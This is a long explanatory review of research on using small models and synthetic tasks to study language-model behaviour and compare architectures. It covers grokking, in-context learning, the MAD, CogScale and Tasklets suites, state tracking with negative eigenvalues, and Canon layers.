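In this account, a model can solve the task by memorization or in-context learning, and whichever it learns first removes most of the loss, leaving little to train the other. More classes slow memorization, and burstiness speeds up in-context learning by providing more examples to copy.

Some results differ between the small networks. Reddy's network always ended up memorizing if even some of the inputs were not bursty, but Chan and colleagues' models learned in context when 10% were not. Training length may explain part of the difference, since Chan and colleagues' models sometimes shifted from in-context learning toward memorization as training went on. With only bursty inputs, Reddy's network never lost the ability to learn in context, although a larger transformer in other work did. Reddy suggests that larger networks may slowly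 memorize a finite training set.

Earlier work that Reddy cites found that induction heads often form in language models just before in-context learning improves abruptly, which partly matches the signature. But Reddy cautions that larger models may also use other mechanisms. Neither study tested the intervention on text. One way to do so would be to train two language models on the same passages, one with the passages in order and the other with passages from different documents mixed together. Mixing would keep word frequencies the same but stop rare words from clustering. If burstiness is the cause, the second model should be worse at learning in context.

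### Grokking: generalization long after memorization

By contrast, researchers discovered grokking in tiny models, then looked for it in large ones. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of arithmetic results. One table was for division modulo 97, in which *x*/*y* is the number whose product with *y* leaves a remainder of *x* when divided by 97. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn the structure from the equations.

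The full table has 9,312 entries, and the network trained on half of them. It got nearly all of these right in under 1,000 steps, while its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance. Accuracy on the unseen half improved little until 100,000 steps and approached 100% only after almost a million. By then the network had gone through its training data about 110,000 times.

Power and colleagues could adjust the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing by changing the share of the table used for training. For a table of combined rearrangements of five objects, with a training share of around 25 to 30%, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the time to generalize by 40 to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would multiply it by roughly five to eight. The time to fit the training data hardly changed. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose almost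 together.

Weight decay improved generalization the most. It more than halved the data needed compared with most other methods, perhaps because the general solution uses smaller weights than a memorized table. The researchers left it out of the million-step run to make the delay more dramatic. The learning rate also had to be within about a factor of ten of the right value.

Such long delays seem to depend on the task being small and exact. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and required an unusual setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treated the delay as a race between memorizing and generalizing, and found that the range of model sizes that reliably grok narrows as the arithmetic table grows. For the moduli 193, 197 and 199, no model size tested showed a delay in every one of the ten repetitions.

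### Does grokking happen in language models?

A language model usually sees most of its training text only once, so it doesn't train for long on examples it has already memorized. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, still looked for a delay between memorization and generalization in ten saved versions of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model, from different points in its training. They counted a training passage as memorized once its loss became low and stayed low. Scores on benchmark questions related to a group of passages rose some time after the model had memorized that group, and the delay was longer for groups it memorized later. They found no single moment when the whole model began to generalize.

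OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. After the loss on memorized passages leveled off, different passages also began to take more similar routes through the experts, which fits a shift toward shared rules.

The evidence for sudden jumps is weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues grouped benchmark questions by when the model's answers became consistently correct, so each group was bound to improve around that time. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) also object that the OLMoE study had no separate validation set and fine-tuned each saved version before testing it, so some of the improvement may not come from pretraining.

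Muckatira and colleagues trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text and tested them on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They split the pairs by whether the phrase that decides the answer appeared word for word in the training text. In five of six suitable grammar tests, the 60-million-parameter model reached 80% accuracy earlier on pairs whose phrase appeared in the text than on the others. The lag was longer than in most random splits of the same size, so split size alone can't explain it. Attention to the word that determines the correct form also became concentrated in a few places.

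But phrases that appear in the training text probably also contain more common words, which could make them easier even without memorization. A random split doesn't control for this. The study also counted a phrase as seen if it appeared at any time in the 2,000 training steps, so some "seen" phrases had not yet appeared when the model first did well. And because it took measurements every 100 steps, the study could show the later group taking at most 20 times as long as the earlier one, far less than the thousandfold delay in modular division.

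The internal signatures are hard to compare because small networks that grok modular addition arrange the numbers in a circle, while the language-model studies measured expert routes and attention to particular words. There is no agreed explanation for grokking even in small networks. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) calls the length of the delay an unresolved question before proposing its own theory.

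The same cure is also untested, since neither language-model study varied weight decay or the share of examples seen. Muckatira and colleagues' models are small enough to make such a test practical. A researcher could delete varying shares of the grammar phrases from the training text, retrain with and without weight decay, and measure the lag each time. If the cause is the same as in modular arithmetic, the lag should grow steeply as the model sees fewer of the phrases, and weight decay should shorten it.

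## Comparing architectures with suites of short tasks

A recall task tests one skill, and Li and Merrill's results suggest that hybrid models owe their advantage to something other than recall. Researchers therefore need more than one task to decide whether to try a new layer in a full training run. They have collected such tasks into suites, which work like the unit tests programmers use to check each part of a program separately. A tiny model trains on each task in minutes.

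Researchers use these suites in the hope that an architecture that scores well will also make a good language model. The designers of MAD, the best-documented suite, checked this on hundreds of language models and found that the link between scores and language model quality was strongest among variants of one architecture. In a later experiment, an older architecture scored near the top on tasks from the same suite but was by far the worst language model in the comparison.

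### The six MAD tasks

MAD stands for mechanistic architecture design and comes from Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*. In these examples, question marks show where the model has to answer:

| Task | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| In-context recall | a b d e f g a ? f ? | b, g (the values that followed a and f) |
| Fuzzy recall | (a d) (b) (d a f) (e g) (d a f) ? ? | e, g (keys and values can span several tokens) |
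| Noisy recall | a b h d e f g i a ? f ? | b, g (h and i are noise) |
| Selective copying | a c – t – ? ? – ? | a, c, t (skipping the blanks) |
| Compression | a e c b h g i, squeezed into one vector | the token at any requested position |
| Memorization | a ? c ? e ? | b, d, f (fixed pairs, learned in training) |

The brackets in the fuzzy example are only for the reader, so the model has to work out where each key ends. In-context recall is the multi-query task from *Zoology* with a smaller vocabulary. In the memorization task, the values never appear in the input, so the model has to store them in its weights.

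The standard recall setting has a vocabulary of 16 tokens and 12,800 training sequences of 128 tokens. The team made it harder in one way at a time, by lengthening the sequences to up to 1,024 tokens, enlarging the vocabulary to up to 128 tokens, or cutting the training set to as few as 800 sequences. For noisy recall, they also raised the share of noise from 20% to 80%. For memorization, they increased the number of facts without adding data, so each fact appeared 32 times on average in the easiest setting and once in the hardest.

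There are 66 settings in total. In each one, the team trained every architecture with three learning rates and two weight decays, for a total of 396 short runs per architecture, and kept the run with the highest accuracy on the evaluation data. An architecture's score on a task is its average accuracy across the settings. Averaging makes a ceiling or floor effect in one setting less likely to hide a real difference. However, choosing runs by their accuracy on the evaluation data probably inflates the scores a little, as Fregonara and colleagues found on MNIST-1D.

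### Giving each design the same memory

Poli and colleagues compared 21 architectures, each with two blocks. A block usually contains one layer that moves information between tokens, such as attention or a recurrent layer, and one that processes each token separately. In the hybrids, which they call *striped*, only one of the two blocks uses attention.

Recall depends on state size, and scores rose with it, so a design could win just by having more memory. To prevent this, the team fixed the total state size at 4,096 numbers for every architecture without attention. For example, their gated linear attention layer has 8 heads that each store a 16-by-16 matrix, or 2,048 numbers per block. Mamba, another recurrent design, stores 4 numbers for each of 256 channels, or 1,024 in each of the model's four Mamba layers.

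Attention's state grows with the length of the input, so its size can't be equalized. Each attention layer stores a key and a value for every token, which at this width is 256 numbers per token. On a 128-token input, that is 32,768 numbers per layer, eight times the limit for the other designs.

The hybrids beat the non-hybrids by 8.1% on average. Their extra memory may explain part of their lead over attention-free designs, but not their lead over pure attention, which has even more memory. Arranging the state in larger heads added only 2.3%, and *mixture-of-experts* layers, like those in OLMoE, added 1.7%.

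### Did the scores predict perplexity?

The team then trained more than 500 language models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on the Pile. For each architecture and compute budget, they trained models of several sizes, fitted a curve to find the best size, and then compared the architectures' perplexities at their respective best sizes. Comparing them at one fixed size would have favored whichever architecture suited that size.

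Suite scores tracked perplexity most clearly across successive versions of Hyena, a gated convolution. The team gave it multiple heads, alternated it with attention, added mixture-of-experts layers and finally split the Hyena layers into experts. Each change raised the suite score, and at every compute budget, perplexity fell roughly linearly as the score rose. Adding attention to Mamba also improved both measures. Across different architecture families, higher scores still tended to go with lower perplexity, but the relationship was noisier.

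The five hundred models represent only about eight architectures, five of which are versions of Hyena. The Mamba result is a single comparison. The Hyena versions are also a favorable test, because the team chose them for their good suite scores. Measuring how often the suite rejects a useful change would require training language models with changes that scored badly.

Scores on the memorization task showed no relationship with perplexity, because they barely varied between architectures. Memorizing facts may still be important for a language model.

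### Limits of two-block models

In a two-block model, the share of blocks with attention can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. In the team's language models, the best share was 25% at every compute budget. The suite could show that mixing Hyena and attention helps, but it couldn't have found the best share, because 25% requires at least four blocks.

Two-block models also provide little information about how to order the layers of a deeper model. In the small models, Hyena followed by attention worked better than the reverse. But when Poli and colleagues tried 12 arrangements of Hyena and attention in a 24-layer model with 750 million parameters, repeating that two-layer pattern 12 times gave the worst perplexity, 9.52. The best arrangement grouped layers of the same kind and reached 9.25. The team acknowledges that it had not yet applied MAD to designs that need more blocks, such as hybrids of three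 kinds of layer.

The suite also gives each architecture a single score, but how language models rank depends on the data. Poli and colleagues trained four of the architectures, with 6 million to 1 billion parameters, on data split into single bytes instead of word pieces. The transformer had the highest perplexity at every compute budget, and even Hyena and Mamba, which use no attention, did better. This ranking differed from the ranking on ordinary text.

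The appendix describes these data as DNA sequences with one byte per nucleotide, so both the subject matter and the tokenization had changed. The experiment can't show which change mattered. Either way, a single suite score can't match two different rankings, so someone designing a model for DNA would have to choose or weight the tasks differently.

### CogScale

Bendi-Ouis, de Coudenhove and Hinaut introduced a suite of 14 tasks in *CogScale* (May 2026), including copying, recall, sorting, forecasting chaotic signals and checking whether brackets match. They tested seven architectures at about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 parameters, using five learning rates and ten random seeds. They argue that training an architecture on massive text datasets is futile if it can't solve basic tasks or come close to a transformer on them.

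Their results show how much the assessment of an architecture can depend on the scoring. In one task, the model has to add up the marked numbers in a sequence. On the easier version, Mamba's best run out of 150 had an error rate of 0.01, but its average error at its best learning rate was above 0.6 at all three sizes. So Mamba can learn the task, but it rarely does with this training setup.

On the harder version of associative recall, even the best architecture, a transformer, had an error rate of 0.67. Transformers solve recall easily in other suites, so the training setup is a more likely cause than a weakness that all seven architectures share. The harder versions also come with more training data, which can make them easier to learn. For example, Mamba's best error on continuing a repeated sequence fell from 0.48 to 0.12 on the harder version. MAD avoids this problem by changing one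 thing at a time.

### Tasklets

*Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, November 2026) collects 16 tasks from earlier architecture papers and tests 24 architectures on them. Most of the models have between 150,000 and 200,000 parameters. With three learning rates per task, the comparison took 1,152 runs of about seven minutes each, or about 134 hours on one consumer graphics card. Adding an architecture takes 48 runs, or less than six hours.

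Attention did best on recall, followed closely by some DeltaNet-type recurrent networks, which can replace the value stored under a key. *Diagonal* recurrent networks, which update each stored number separately, mostly struggled with recall and copying. Almost every architecture passed the memorization task, so it again did not distinguish between them. Nearly all had trouble with counting, and even more trouble with sorting tokens by frequency.

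The ranking reversed on *state tracking*, which means keeping a result up to date as changes arrive one by one. In one task, the model outputs a running sum, keeping only the last digit. For the inputs 2, 7, 5 and 9, the correct outputs are 2, 9, 4 and 3. In the other task, it outputs the combined effect of successive rearrangements of five objects. Only the LSTM and the GRU did well. These are older, *nonlinear* recurrent networks, in which each new state is a nonlinear function of the previous one. Attention and the newer linear recurrent networks scored near zero.

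A model can score near zero on state tracking even if it gets many answers right, because a sequence counts as correct only if all of its roughly 127 answers are right. A model that gets each answer right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would score only 0.99¹²⁷, or about 28%. To reach 90%, the level at which Zuhri and colleagues count a task as solved, it would need to get each answer right about 99.9% of the time. Zuhri and colleagues used only one random seed.

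The nonlinear networks may recall poorly partly because their memory is small. The GRU's memory holds 256 numbers (64 in each of four layers), whereas DeltaNet's holds 4,096. A recall input contains up to 64 pairs, and at that maximum the GRU has 4 numbers per pair and DeltaNet has 64. *Improved State Mixing in Higher-order and Block Diagonal Linear Recurrent Networks* (Dubinin, Orvieto and Effenberger, 2026) allowed hidden sizes of up to 6,144, and an LSTM scored 100% on MAD's in-context recall task.

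### Linear networks that can track state

The failure of the linear networks on state tracking depends partly on one setting. At each step, DeltaNet multiplies its state by the matrix $I - \beta k k^{\top}$, where *k* is a key of length 1 and β controls how much of the old content the layer removes. For the key (1, −1)/√2, two values of β give

$$\beta = 1:\ \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \beta = 2:\ \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

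The first matrix replaces two stored values with their average, which erases the difference between them. The second swaps them, which is what tracking rearrangements requires. Standard DeltaNet keeps β below 1. Letting β go up to 2 allows the matrix to have *negative eigenvalues*, so it can reverse the sign of part of the state. In Tasklets, Gated DeltaProduct, a relative of DeltaNet designed for state tracking, ran without this option.

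In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a Gated DeltaNet with and without negative eigenvalues on short programs that swap the values of five variables. The network had to give the final value of one variable. With negative eigenvalues, it remained almost perfect after 128 updates. Without them, its accuracy was 22%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Dubinin and colleagues designed another linear network, which mixes its stored numbers in small blocks. With blocks of five, it tracked rearrangements of five objects perfectly. A network therefore doesn't have to be nonlinear to track state, even though only nonlinear ones did well in Tasklets.

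### From the suite to a language model

Zuhri and colleagues did not train any language models, so Tasklets provides no evidence that its scores predict language-model loss. Its state-tracking results are a reason to doubt that they do. A researcher who rejected every architecture that failed these tasks would have kept the LSTM but rejected the transformer, which, as Merrill and colleagues note, is the standard backbone of language models. Better tuning wouldn't remove the transformer's weakness because, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the hardest state-tracking problems for inputs of every length.

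Dubinin and colleagues compared the two kinds of test directly. They ran several architectures on three MAD tasks (in-context recall, selective copying and compression) and on rearrangements of five objects. They then trained language models of about 210 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text. The last column shows how often the language model could retrieve a fact planted in a long text, where guessing would be right 25% of the time:

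| Architecture | Average on three MAD tasks | In-context recall | Rearrangements | Language-model perplexity | Retrieval by the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 88.9% | 100% | 14% | 16.6 | 99% |
| DeltaProduct | 91.1% | 100% | 14% | 17.2 | 99% |
| Mamba-2 | 84.4% | 100% | 26% | 18.7 | 29% |
| Block-diagonal, blocks of 4 | 92.4% | 100% | 88% | 20.4 | 28% |
| Diagonal | 78.0% | 78% | 22% | 20.7 | 28% |
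| LSTM | 91.6% | 100% | 100% | 31.6 | 23% |

The model with the higher MAD average is also the better language model in 7 of the 15 pairs, a decision accuracy of 47%. When the other variants that Dubinin and colleagues tested are included, the accuracy is 46%. Some of the differences in score are too small to mean much. The diagonal network appears twice in their results, as the simplest case of two designs, and scored 78.0% and 79.6%. But noise can't explain why the LSTM has the second-highest average in the table and almost twice the perplexity of DeltaNet.

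The rearrangement task is an even worse predictor, with 2 correct out of the 14 pairs that differ. Its training data was limited, and DeltaProduct can solve the task with more. Dubinin and colleagues explain the mismatch by noting that perplexity on web text depends mostly on local patterns and retrieval. Few tokens require the model to track a changing state.

The recall column is more worrying, because retrieval does matter for perplexity. Five of the six architectures solved in-context recall perfectly, but only two could retrieve planted facts when trained as language models. The task was too easy to separate the architectures. Learning recall from dedicated data also didn't guarantee learning it from ordinary text, as with the recurrent models Lindqvist and Orvieto studied.

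### Is state tracking useful in a language model?

Merrill and colleagues built a large model around an architecture that passes these tests. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter transformer with Gated DeltaNet layers that have negative eigenvalues. A small version of this hybrid solves recall, state tracking and a task that combines them. The large version reached the original transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer training tokens.

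The gain may have a cause other than state tracking, so it doesn't clearly validate the unit tests. When the team removed the negative eigenvalues from the small hybrid, its state-tracking accuracy at 128 updates fell from nearly perfect to 36%. But Gated DeltaNet language models of up to about 1 billion parameters scaled in much the same way with or without them. If state tracking were the main reason for the lower loss, removing the negative eigenvalues should have made these models clearly worse. Merrill and colleagues concede that some other property of Gated DeltaNet may explain the gain, although the version without negative eigenvalues might still be able to solve some problems that transformers can't.

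State tracking may still help on particular kinds of text. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) reports that allowing negative eigenvalues in DeltaNet models with 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters left overall validation perplexity about the same or slightly worse. Perplexity fell on code and mathematics, where a model more often has to follow changing values, and rose slightly on trivia questions, which depend on memorized facts. Researchers should therefore compare a task score with the loss on text that requires the same skill, because an average over all text can hide the effect.

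### Interpreting a failed or passed task

A failure on a task is worth taking seriously if another architecture passes with the same data and a similar amount of memory, and if the failure persists across learning rates and random seeds. Associative recall in CogScale doesn't meet the first condition, because no architecture passed. If a failure meets both conditions, the researcher can expect the target to have trouble wherever it needs that skill. For a transformer, that includes predicting the result of a program with many successive updates, unless the model can write out the intermediate values. Such a failure is not enough to predict a high average loss, so it is a poor reason to abandon a design before training at least a small language model.

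A pass shows that the architecture can represent the skill and learn it from data devoted to it, at the lengths and sizes tested. The tasks are also useful for debugging a new layer, since a layer meant to improve recall probably has a fault if it fails a recall task. A pass doesn't show whether a language model will use the skill. Researchers can find that out by testing a trained model for it, as Dubinin and colleagues did with planted facts.

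The evidence for using a suite's average score is strongest for choosing between variants of one architecture, as with Hyena. For choosing between architecture families, it is safer to compare small language models trained on the same kind of data as the target model.

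## Pretraining small models on generated skills and simple stories

Training small language models on text like the target model's training data is the safest way to compare architecture families, but it reveals differences only in skills the small models learn. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) found that models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, couldn't answer simple two-step reasoning questions. Many academic architecture papers use models of this size.

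He instead pretrained even smaller models on generated data that gave them plenty of practice in one skill at a time. These experiments led him to a component called the Canon layer, which later improved models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on real text. But its most striking benefit on the generated tasks, deeper reasoning, has not been confirmed in those models. Other researchers have trained very small models on children's stories in simple English.

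### What small web-text runs can't show

Allen-Zhu's two-step test gives three people's birth years, then matches each person with a new one born in the same year. For example, if Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann, the model has to complete "Bob was born in the year of" without writing out intermediate steps. Guessing among the three years would be right 33% of the time, and the models scored 30 to 36%. When every architecture is guessing, the scores don't show which one reasons better.

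On tests that the models can partly do, random variation can hide differences between designs. Allen-Zhu trained the same transformer with eight random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the data. Accuracy varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), 3 points on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and 1 to 3 points on most other standard benchmarks. On two tests of extracting facts from documents, it varied by 8 and 9 points. Accuracy still varied substantially when only the starting weights changed. At this scale, a 2-point lead from one run of each design is therefore weak evidence that one design is better.

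Perplexity is steadier, but it averages over every skill that helps predict text. Allen-Zhu argues that recurrent models like Mamba often reach low perplexity early because they memorize quickly, yet do poorly on complex reasoning. He also argues that if web text has few problems of intermediate difficulty, a model may learn the hard ones suddenly and unpredictably, or not at all.

### Four criteria and five tasks

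Allen-Zhu chose his tasks by four criteria:

1. A task must not be shallow. He excludes recall and copying because a network with very few layers can solve them.
2. The model has to reason internally, without writing out steps. A model that manages four steps internally for each of eight written ones can reason 32 steps deep, but only the four reflect its architecture.
3. The task should not depend on *length generalization*, the ability to handle inputs longer than those in training. Results on this vary too much with the random seed.
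4. The skill should matter in practice. Adding ten-digit numbers doesn't qualify, since a language model can leave that to a calculator.

The five tasks he built are:

| Task | Skill | What the model has to do | Hardest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depo | Reasoning depth | Follow a chain of links listed in random order | 375 links and 8 steps, or 125 links and 16 steps |
| Brevo | Reasoning breadth | List everything an item depends on, prerequisites first | 110 items |
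| Capo | Knowledge capacity | Memorize invented biographies | 2 million people |
| Mano | Knowledge manipulation | Evaluate a nested arithmetic expression | 16 operations |
| Lano | Language structure | Write sentences that obey an ambiguous grammar | Sentences of up to 1,000 tokens |

In Brevo, the model must list each item after everything it depends on, so it has to work out most of the structure before it writes its first token. An answer with one missing or misplaced item counts as wrong. Capo measures how many bits of information a model stores per parameter after seeing each biography 100 times. With 1,000 repetitions, most differences between architectures disappear. Lano uses nested rules, as the Random Hierarchy Model does, but different rules can produce the same few tokens, and only the rest of the sentence shows which rule produced them.

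### Depo and Mano step by step

For Depo, the generator arranges items in a cycle, such as A → D → B → E → C → A. It then lists the links in random order and asks for the item a given number of steps after another:

> B E, C A, D B, A D, E C. Which item is 3 steps after D?

The link "D B" leads from D to B, "B E" leads to E, and "E C" leads to C, which is the answer. The model has to produce C directly. If the links were in order, it could read a fixed distance ahead, but they are shuffled, so it has to do a separate lookup for each step.

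Because the items form a cycle, every question has an answer, however many steps it involves. Small cycles make some many-step questions easier, since eight steps around a three-item cycle end at the same place as two. The training data include many small cycles and every number of steps up to the maximum, so the model can progress from easy questions to hard ones. Allen-Zhu tested the model only on cycles of the largest size.

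Depo has two versions. In one, each item's name is one or two tokens long. In the harder one, names are five to seven tokens long and drawn from a tiny vocabulary, so the model also has to tell similar names apart.

Mano uses arithmetic modulo 23, where only the remainder after division by 23 counts. Each operator comes before the two values it applies to, so the expression needs no brackets:

> + × 7 9 − 4 15

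This means (7 × 9) + (4 − 15). The product is 63, which leaves a remainder of 17. The difference is −11, which is equivalent to 12. Their sum is 29, so the answer is 6.

The input doesn't include the fact that 7 × 9 gives 17. The model has to store the addition, subtraction and multiplication tables in its weights, which together have 3 × 23 × 23 = 1,587 entries, and combine them in the right order. In Depo, by contrast, all the facts are in the input. A network that is good at one kind of reasoning can therefore be weak at the other.

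### A grid of twelve comparisons

Results still vary randomly when the training data are generated. On Mano, smaller models sometimes beat larger ones even when Allen-Zhu took the best of eight runs (two seeds at each of four learning rates). A model has to learn short expressions before longer ones, and when it starts learning the longer ones depends partly on chance.

He tested each architecture at three levels of data difficulty and four model sizes. The models have 8 or 12 layers and a width of 512 or 768, and the largest is about the size of GPT-2 small. An architecture that wins in most of the twelve combinations is a safer choice than one that wins in only one. Capo needs a wider range of model sizes because it measures storage per parameter. All architectures train for the same number of steps on the same data, so the scores show how quickly they learn a skill. A low score doesn't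 prove that an architecture could never learn it.

The grid can take more compute than the web-text run it replaces. The follow-up study, *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (Allen-Zhu, 2025), puts one run on a generated task at 10 to 128 GPU-hours. With four learning rates in each cell, Depo takes 48 runs per architecture, or up to about 6,000 GPU-hours. At the study's rate for real pretraining, a 1.3-billion-parameter run on 100 billion tokens takes only about 700 GPU-hours. The grid does take less compute than the much larger runs that reveal the differences on real text, which take about 40,000 GPU-hours each at 8 billion parameters.

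### Canon layers

A transformer normally needs two attention layers to complete "A B … A ?" with B. In the induction heads that Reddy studied, the first layer only passes information from each token to the next, and attention is a wasteful way to move information by one position.

A *Canon layer* does this local step directly. At each position, it adds a weighted sum of the current token's internal values and those of the three tokens before it:

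$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{j=0}^{3} w_j \odot h_{t-j}$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of numbers representing token *t*, each $w_j$ is a list of learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. This is a very short convolution. It can go in four places in each block of the network:

- A: before the attention layer
- B: on the queries, keys and values inside it
- C: before the layer that processes tokens separately
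- D: inside that layer

Using all four adds less than half a percent to the parameters of a GPT-2-sized model.

When Allen-Zhu trained transformers on Depo questions of up to eight steps, the ordinary model scored near zero even on four-step questions. With Canon layers, it scored above 50% on eight-step questions. In the version of Depo with long names, the ordinary transformer failed completely, but the one with Canon layers reached high accuracy at 16 steps. He summarizes this as a two- to fourfold gain in reasoning depth. On Brevo and Mano, Canon layers let the models handle problems about 30% larger.

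Saving one attention layer can't explain a gain that large. Putting Canon layers only in the first block recovered a small part of it. In some settings, the ordinary model learned one-step questions as quickly as the model with Canon layers, and fell behind only on questions with two or more steps. Allen-Zhu argues that the lower layers must keep adjusting as the model learns longer chains, and that Canon layers let these corrections reach earlier tokens more easily. He adds that an ordinary transformer could reach comparable accuracy with unlimited training, so the fourfold figure applies to learning under a fixed training budget.

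Canon layers also changed the ranking of recurrent architectures. With them, gated linear attention, the simplest, handled four steps instead of one and roughly matched Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. Those two already contain a short convolution in place B. When Allen-Zhu removed it from Mamba-2, performance fell to the level of plain gated linear attention. Researchers comparing architectures can therefore credit a complicated memory mechanism with a benefit that comes from a small convolution next to it.

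### Which findings reappeared on real text

Allen-Zhu first checked these findings on web text at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. For Part 4.2, he trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. This table compares the results:

| Finding on the generated tasks | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3–8 billion parameters, 1–2 trillion tokens |
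|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Gain in every comparison |
| With Canon layers, gated linear attention matches Gated DeltaNet and beats Mamba-2 | Differences within the noise | Yes, on average benchmark accuracy |
| Canon layers help gated linear attention most and Mamba-2 least | Not visible | Mostly |
| Recurrent models retrieve less reliably than transformers | Visible, but less clear | Clear at every size |
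| Recurrent models learn multi-step reasoning more slowly than transformers | All models guess | Almost all models guess |

Adding Canon layers to transformers raised their average accuracy on 13 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.5 points. These gains are small, and Allen-Zhu varied the learning rate instead of repeating runs with new seeds. But the Canon model did better than an ordinary transformer in all eight comparisons at the same size, learning rate and amount of data. If each comparison were a coin flip, the chance of that would be 1 in 256.

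At 8 billion parameters, the Canon model reached the ordinary model's final score on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, with about 28% fewer tokens. Smoothing the accuracy curve changed this estimate by only about 2 percentage points.

In the large transformer experiments, the Canon models also applied *rotary position encoding* (RoPE), which gives attention the distance between tokens, to only a quarter of the usual dimensions, so the gain can only be attributed to the two changes together. It is also unclear why the gain was not visible at 100 billion tokens, because the later runs used both more data and better data.

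The evidence for recurrent models is more mixed. Allen-Zhu gave the three designs equal memory and improved two of them before the comparison. Without Canon layers, Gated DeltaNet beat gated linear attention on the 13 benchmarks at every size, by up to 1.1 points. With Canon layers, the two were within 0.3 points of each other and their training losses were nearly the same, but Gated DeltaNet still led by 1 point on MMLU at 8 billion parameters.

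The predicted order of gains held for training loss, which fell most for gated linear attention and least for Mamba-2 in all eight settings. It did not always hold for benchmark accuracy. At 3 billion parameters, Mamba-2 gained 1.2 points, as much as gated linear attention and more than Gated DeltaNet. At 1.3 billion parameters, Canon layers lowered Mamba-2's MMLU score by about 2 points, and the deficit lasted through the second half of training, although Allen-Zhu had concluded from the generated tasks that the layers never hurt.

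The result on reasoning depth, the most dramatic one from the generated tasks, is still untested on real text. On the birth-year questions, even the 8-billion-parameter models mostly guessed, except for the transformers, which scored about 50%. Most of the transformers' advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

Allen-Zhu concludes that the generated tasks are better for comparing architectures, because they reveal differences that don't appear in real pretraining. This is reasonable for skills that models may learn better from future training data. But if no target model has learned a skill, researchers can't check whether the proxy ranks architectures correctly on it. To make that check possible, they could add multi-step examples to the web text used to train a few mid-sized models, then compare the resulting architecture rankings with Depo's.

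### Evidence from others on Canon layers

Both studies are by the same researcher, and there is little independent evidence. Forgather's *Canon Layer Experiments*, part of the documentation for a model-training software project, reports a test of 4-million-parameter models trained for one pass over a shortened version of TinyStories. The ordinary transformer had a loss of 1.301, and adding Canon layers in all four places lowered it to 1.226. This supports the basic claim in a very different setting.

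Using Canon layers only at place B gave the lowest loss, 1.215, while using them at both A and B gave 1.260. This conflicts with Allen-Zhu's finding that their benefits add up across places. The test used one learning rate, with no reported repeat runs, so the ranking of these variants may be partly due to chance. The experiment supports another of Allen-Zhu's findings, that Canon layers partly replace position encoding. Removing RoPE raised the loss by 5.0% in the ordinary model but by only 1.0% with Canon layers in all four places.

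Some much larger models now use similar components. Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, has four short convolutions in each layer. Two act on the keys and values, and two act on the outputs of the attention and expert layers. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* gives much the same rationale as Allen-Zhu, that the convolutions free the other components from handling local information. But Raschka points out in notes on the architecture that the release includes no experiment that isolates their effect, so Inkling shows only that its developers consider short convolutions worth using at that scale.

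### Are recall and copying too shallow?

Allen-Zhu's first criterion excludes the tasks that other researchers have relied on most. He supports it by showing that a two-layer transformer only 16 numbers wide can copy 500 tokens perfectly. A one-step recall test would not have shown most of what Canon layers do, because in some settings their advantage began at two steps. Mamba-2's designers proposed a way of setting its starting weights to improve recall, but it had no measurable benefit on his five tasks and often made results worse.

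Evidence from real language models supports the use of short synthetic tasks. In *Zoology*, giving a gated convolution model the recall ability it lacked closed almost all of its perplexity gap with attention. Scores on MAD, a set of tasks that includes recall and copying, tracked perplexity across versions of Hyena.

The disagreement is partly about what a proxy should predict. The short-task studies mainly predict perplexity, which Allen-Zhu considers a poor measure of ability. His runs at 8 billion parameters give this view some support. Every recurrent model had lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than the ordinary transformer but was worse at retrieving a birth year stated among 500 tokens of unrelated text.

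The same result is also a good reason to keep recall tests. Retrieving a birth year takes only one step, but it clearly separated the architectures at every size. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the best 8-billion-parameter recurrent model answered 68% of questions correctly, while both transformers exceeded 97%. The two-step questions, which better fit Allen-Zhu's criterion, barely separated the architectures.

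A recall test's usefulness seems to depend more on its difficulty than on its number of steps. In a popular test, the model has to find a "magic number" in a long text. With 500 tokens of text, all 24 model configurations that Allen-Zhu trained on 1 trillion tokens scored at least 99.4%. He suggests that the artificial sentence containing the number stands out in a way that a birth year doesn't. But on the version of Depo with long names, recurrent models struggled to reach 99% accuracy even on one-step questions, so one-step recall can be hard if the names are confusing enough.

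Recall tests may still rank recurrent models wrongly. In Tasklets, some DeltaNet-type networks came close to attention on recall. In the large runs, Gated DeltaNet with Canon layers had no consistent advantage over gated linear attention at finding birth years in 2,000 tokens of text. At 8 billion parameters, it scored 68% and gated linear attention scored 67%, but at 3 billion the scores were 55% and 71%.

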